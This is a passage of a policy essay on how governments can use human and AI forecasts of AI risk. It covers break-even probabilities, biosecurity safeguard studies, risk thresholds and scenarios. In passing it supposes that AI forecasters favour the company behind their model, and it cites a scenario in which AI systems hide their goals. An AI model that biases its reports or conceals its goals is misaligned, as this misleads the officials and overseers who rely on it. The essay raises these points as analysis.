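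**Decades ahead.** Alexander also asked a second AI system and a human superforecaster his question about infections. The system gave 8.8% and the superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement with the first system is reassuring about its competence, but all three could be wrong about 2040. Developers often test a system on past events instead of waiting for forecasts to resolve, which works only if the model doesn't know what happened. Testing a fifteen-year forecast this way would require a capable model with no knowledge of the last fifteen years, because telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well.

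**Shared errors.** Different bots do not give fully independent forecasts. In a survey after the spring tournament, all of the ten best-placed outside developers who replied were using versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and bots built on such similar models probably share many mistakes. Combining a few good bots helped slightly in the spring, but adding weaker ones reduced accuracy. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An organiser would do better with three or four strong systems that use different companies' models.

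AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, just as people have. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year, and that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Part of the reason may be that AI forecasters are instructed to favour the status quo, which helps on most subjects but hurts on one that is changing fast.

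AI forecasters may also have a conflict of interest. A system that runs on an OpenAI model may have to forecast whether OpenAI's products will cause a disaster. None of the comparisons above tests for this bias, but organisers could look for it by comparing systems built on different companies' models. If an OpenAI-based system gave a serious accident a 2% chance at OpenAI and 4% at Anthropic, while an Anthropic-based system gave the reverse, each forecast would favour the company behind the model. If the systems agreed on both figures, there would be no sign of favouritism, though both might still underestimate the risk across the industry.

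### Combining AI with the human panels

The simplest way to combine human and AI forecasters is to let people use AI as an assistant. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24–28%. In 2019 a system called SAGE, which combined volunteers with machine learning, beat two rival systems on more than 400 questions, according to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020). Good Judgment uses AI to generate questions and write reports, but always keeps people involved in its work for clients.

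Those results show that AI helps people, but not that people still improve on the best AI systems. An expert who only approves a draft adds no information. If every panellist starts from the same draft, they will also share its mistakes, and the organisers will lose their independent opinions. It would be better to collect each person's own forecast first, then show her the AI's probability, reasons and sources, and let her revise. The organisers can later score both forecasts to find out whether the AI helped.

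This also keeps people thinking about the question. Harford argues that a forecasting exercise is valuable partly because experts and decision-makers have to work through the possibilities together, which an official who gets a forecast by pressing a button doesn't do.

A separate AI panel beside the two human ones seems the best choice for most exercises on AI. According to Hypermind's *Usage & Benefits*, its platform can already do something similar by computing a separate crowd forecast for each group of forecasters. The AI panel could cover the whole list of benefits and risks, leaving people to concentrate on the questions where the AI forecasts differ or where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

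Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which also gives the AI systems' reasons. The experts answered only six of the questions, which shows how many more questions AI systems can cover. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, but the expert survey closed on 27 July and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so some of the differences may come from up to eight weeks of news. Organisers can avoid this by running the AI systems on the day the human survey closes.

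## Using the probabilities in a policy decision

Some critics think governments should ignore forecasts of human extinction from AI, however carefully the organisers collected them. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts to justify restricting what people may do, but not to people making the forecasts or companies using them.

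### The case against the numbers

A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability alone isn't one. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, an official would ask for their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore examine the known ways to justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic, and conclude that all of them fail.

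The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The choice of which drivers count as similar might change the answer by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people could control it.

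A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, but nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the one for asteroid strikes. Scientists have never observed a strike large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often such strikes happen by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests.

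That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

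People often trust a forecaster who can't explain her judgement if she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that scoring can't detect errors about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. If true probabilities range evenly from 0% to 100%, this matters on only one question in a hundred, and she loses an average of

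0.01 × (0.01² / 3) = 0.00000033

Luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3 Brier points, and they calculate that it would take around a trillion questions to show that she was the worse forecaster.

That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. That is many more than the XPT's 172, but researchers could collect them. It would be much harder to test whether someone can tell one in a million from one in a thousand. Nobody would know, either, whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to AI.

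The essay also argues that the forecasts are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. It adds that the log penalty is harsh on answers near 0%, which may give an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the higher end of her range. This second argument is weaker than it looks. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the average, about 1%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected harm.

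Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on these. They think such forecasts could support less drastic policies, such as preparing for job losses. On extinction, they want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were tiny.

### Deciding without a number

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that people who reject these probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. That is a claim about the same unprecedented event, and a reader of their essay asked how they could know it if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader also suggested that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

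Hickman, who works for Metaculus, adds that people can follow a number as it changes. In the winter of 2021–22, one magazine wrote that Russia probably wouldn't invade Ukraine, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and another outlet said it wouldn't happen. Over the same weeks, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% to 45%, and then to 70% two weeks before the invasion. This is a fair example of a useful forecast, although Metaculus would naturally choose it, and the question resolved within months.

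Numbers also make inconsistent beliefs easier to find than phrases like "very unlikely" do. Hickman unintentionally gives an example when she imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. Together, those two figures imply a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate.

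Tetlock and Karger argue generally for using numbers because policy debates already rest on probabilities and nobody can check vague predictions. They weren't replying to this essay, though Karger commented on a draft of it. Their argument doesn't show that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction well. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* quotes Tetlock calling forecasting a complement to expert analysis, not a substitute for it.

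Narayanan and Kapoor would still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people. That principle is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download, which would certainly hurt some companies to prevent an uncertain harm to everyone. It is much less relevant when a government decides whether to fund safety research or extra hospital beds. An official who approves or rejects that spending acts on some view of the risk, whether or not she writes it down.

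### The probability at which a measure pays for itself

She may not need a precise view. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm by a tenth, for example from 50% to 45%. If the harm has probability *p*, the measure prevents an average of *p* × 0.1 × $100 billion. It pays for itself when *p* is above

cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the harm) = 2 / (0.1 × 100) = 20%.

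The official now only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 20%. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and its experts 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If every such event did that much damage, the measure would be worth $7 billion on the superforecasters' figure and $6.2 billion on the experts'. The official should pay for it either way, and has no reason to find out which group is right. (An event that killed 50 people might do far less damage, so a real calculation would need a separate forecast of the cost.)

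A policy can be worth its cost under one group's forecast of catastrophe but not under the other's. If each death is valued at $10 million, as in Manifold's question, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people does $8,000 trillion of harm. The table compares three hypothetical policies with forecasts from LEAP and the XPT.

| Cost of measure | Harm | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Superforecasters | Experts |
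|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 billion accident or attack by 2050 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 62% |
| $400 billion | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 5% | 2.13% | 12% |
| $2 billion | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 0.00025% | 2.13% | 12% |

Only for the $400 billion measure does the decision depend on which group is right. The measure would be worth about $170 billion if the superforecasters are right and $960 billion if the experts are. An official deciding whether to adopt it has good reason to pay for more research into why the groups disagree.

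The last row is the kind of result that worries Narayanan and Kapoor. When the harm is this large, almost anything seems worth doing, even if the chance of catastrophe is only one in 400,000. But the calculation assumes that spending $2 billion would remove a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a millionth, the break-even probability would be 25%, and neither group's forecast would justify the spending. The two groups' forecasts of the danger differ by a factor of almost six, while guesses about how well a safety measure works could easily differ by a factor of thousands. Officials should probably spend more time estimating how well the measure works than how likely the catastrophe is.

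The calculation also leaves out who pays and who gains, and it counts a dollar of damage in 2050 the same as a dollar today. If the government discounts future harm by 2% a year, the break-even probability in the first row rises from 20% to 32%. If the rules delay useful products, $1 billion of lost benefits would raise the original 20% to 30%. However, a government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster from which nobody could recover, much as people buy fire insurance although it costs more than the average payout. A measure that the government can cancel next year is also worth trying at a lower probability than one it can't undo.

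A subtler problem is that forecasters may already have allowed for the measure. Another reader of the essay on extinction used asteroids to explain this. If astronomers found one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast that includes their efforts would be low. It would be absurd to conclude from the low forecast that nobody needs to try. Suppose the risk from some AI system is 10% without safeguards and 2% with them, and forecasters are 90% sure that governments will require them. They will report

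0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%.

An official who decides that 2.8% is too small to need safeguards will have raised the risk to 10%.

### Asking about the danger and the safeguards

Organisers can avoid this by asking for the risk with and without a particular safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a study of whether AI could help people cause an epidemic. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated the chance again under various conditions.

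| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of practical knowledge | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| AI gives them that skill, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' answers as similar, but its summary gives only the experts' medians. Under the two kinds of safeguards, AI companies would stop users from getting around their models' safety rules, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

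These are much better questions for a policymaker than the chance of extinction by 2100. They cover a single year in the near future, and the last two answers give an estimate of the safeguards' effect. If AI did give non-experts the skill, the safeguards would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, saving at least 850 lives a year on average. At $10 million a life, that would be worth $8.5 billion a year. An official would still need to know exactly what the package contained. One part of the summary also mentions a requirement that companies keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody outside could download and alter them. That could be the most expensive item for developers of open models, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it as their example of a sacrifice that needs justifying.

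One of the conditions was met almost immediately. In April 2025, the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the virologists, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. An official who took the table literally would have raised the risk estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later panel did not show the increase in worry that the earlier one had predicted. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which the institute began after August 2025. AI had by then passed the virologists' test, but the median participant gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The new question was also slightly broader, since it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage.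 The two panels were different, and some members of the later one may not have known about the test result. Still, the comparison suggests that people's predictions of how worried they would be are a poor guide to how worried they become, so organisers should ask again once a condition has come true.

The second panel also forecast the result of a trial that tested whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work. The trial found no significant benefit from the systems of mid-2025, which surprised most of the panel. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 then lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the risk if a repeat of the trial were to find that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. A government could use that estimate to decide now what it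 will do if the next trial finds such an effect.

### Fixed limits on risk

Some industries have a risk limit that applies to every product. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on discussions around the AI Action Summit, gives the example of US aviation. The chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Participants thought a similar limit would be hard to set for AI, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents from which to calculate a rate. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

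The OECD and several research institutes asked 166 experts about such limits in autumn 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the experts' average agreement with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts agreed that a lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes limits hard to set and apply (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay within them (1.44). The survey collected opinions and didn't test any method of estimating risk. But the experts' doubts deserve attention because the group included many of the people governments would ask to estimate risk.

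They still wanted to use limits, though. They agreed that estimates of risk should inform decisions about releasing an AI system (1.22), and that a company should examine a system further if its estimated risk exceeds the limit (1.49). On average, they were neutral about automatically banning its release (0.00). That seems sensible when nobody fully trusts the estimate, because a forecast above the limit can trigger an investigation with little downside, even if it is too weak to justify a ban.

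The experts also leaned towards using risk limits to set limits on AI capabilities (0.56), which are easier to check. For example, a government might accept at most a 1% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert forecast a 1.5% chance if an AI system matches the virologists, which is over the limit, so the government could require safeguards for any system that passes the test. The 0.3% from the later panel shows how easily such a rule could be based on the wrong figure.

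### Scenarios without probabilities

The OECD and the British government have both published scenarios for AI in 2030 without probabilities. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD report, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They write that the evidence is too uncertain to assign probabilities, and that policymakers should consider all four. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios and treats their likelihood as outside its scope. It argues that calculation can't help much when people don't know the range of possible outcomes.

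| | OECD, February 2026 | United Kingdom, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Speed of AI progress | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation |
| Slowest progress | AI stays at roughly its level of late 2025 | AI keeps improving, but more slowly after 2028 |
| Fastest progress | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems hide their goals |

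Scenarios are useful for finding the assumptions in a plan. A department that expects AI to create as many office jobs as it destroys can ask what would happen to its budget under "Transformation Economy", the British scenario in which AI displaces many office workers and most of the profits go abroad. The British scenarios also assume that the UK government takes no action, which avoids the asteroid problem and lets officials add a policy to each one and consider what would change.

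Scenario writers can't avoid judging what is likely. When the Government Office for Science produced its first set in 2023, it started with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. Its researchers removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. Removing a combination in effect gives it a probability close to zero. The OECD included a scenario in which AI stops improving, but the British scenarios published four months later did not. By late 2026 AI had moved well beyond its level of the previous autumn, so the British choice looks better. But someone reading either document that summer would have had no figure for how likely a standstill was.

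Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched the two middle paths. However, all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Their views are useful, but nobody can put them into a break-even calculation or score them in 2030.

It seems best to use both methods, starting with the scenarios. For example, a $2 billion retraining fund might save $10 billion if AI progress is rapid and nothing otherwise. The scenarios would show that the fund's value depends on rapid progress. The official could then calculate that the fund is worthwhile only if the probability of rapid progress is above 20%, and look for a forecast. In the Chicago survey of economic forecasts, the average probability of rapid progress by 2030 was 12.6% among superforecasters and 16.1% among AI experts. Both are below 20%,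 so the groups' disagreement wouldn't matter here either. But the respondents answered before much of the progress of 2026, and most panels have underestimated AI's abilities, so 16% is too close to 20% to rely on. A cheaper fund that could expand later would be a safer choice.

### What governments have done with crowd forecasts

In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished somebody would give him the odds. Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues recounted this in *Geopolitical Forecasting* (2021) and found that the US government's forecasting was still underdeveloped almost fifty years later.

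Government agencies can have accurate forecasts and still make little use of them. From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies had their own prediction market on a classified network, where about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. These were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one insider's estimate that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. No agency wanted to run it permanently, and its funding ended in 2020. None of the people interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to use results of the prediction polls from IARPA's tournament in a finished report.

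Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how such projects could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied. About 60% pointed to how the agencies work. Analysts gained nothing by citing the forecasts, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. About 56% said that decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48% that people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned distrust of the method. The researchers found many of these people through earlier forecasting projects, so they probably viewed such projects more favorably than most officials do.

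One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That may well be true, and it is a reason to work out the break-even probability before commissioning a forecast. If no plausible forecast would change the decision, the government doesn't need to pay for one. Another interviewee thought that forecasters preferred questions with measurable answers to questions that mattered for policy. The most common suggested remedy was for a senior official to ask to see the forecasts, because analysts would then have a reason to include them.

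Governments have also used crowd forecasting in foreign affairs. The think tank CNAS (2017) describes how a US State Department bureau that deals with drugs and law enforcement used Good Judgment's forecasting tournaments, and Sweden runs the public platform Glimt. For AI, the clearest connection between a crowd forecast and governments is Hypermind's exercise for the OECD, but the OECD's public accounts don't link it to any decision. The evidence of influence is stronger for the British scenarios. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the earlier set to test their policies, though it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result.

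### A checklist for the official

The professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how many people had made a forecast, who they were, how they had reached it and how accurate they had been before. An official who receives a probability about AI should ask for all of that and a little more:

1. **What has to happen, and by when?** "AI risk" may mean 50 deaths by 2050 or human extinction by 2100. Read the resolution criteria, including the rule for deciding whether AI was the cause.
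2. **Who answered?** Ask how many people the organisers invited, how many replied, and whether any of them would gain from a high or a low figure.
3. **What did each group say?** Get the median, the mean and the middle half of the answers for experts and superforecasters separately. A single combined figure can hide a sixfold disagreement.
4. **What were their reasons?** Read a few explanations from people at both ends of the range. If the government may have to defend a costly restriction in public, it will need these more than the number.
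5. **How good is their record, and on what?** Accuracy on test scores a year ahead is weak evidence about a catastrophe decades away. Check whether the group beat a simple rule such as "no change".
6. **When did they answer?** A forecast about AI from before the latest important result may be out of date within months. Ask the organisers to repeat the question if a condition in it has since come true.
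7. **What did they assume about governments?** If the forecasters expected the measure under discussion to go ahead, their figure can't show that the measure is unnecessary.
8. **Where is the break-even probability?** Work it out before looking at the forecasts, so that nobody can adjust the costs to suit the answer. If both groups are clearly on the same side of it, stop arguing about which is right.
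9. **How much of the risk would the measure remove?** Find out who estimated this and how. If nobody did, commission that forecast next.
10. **What if the number is wrong by a factor of ten?** Try the decision again with a tenth of the probability and with ten times as much. If the answer changes, look for a version of the measure that starts small, and agree now on the result that would lead the government to expand it or end it.
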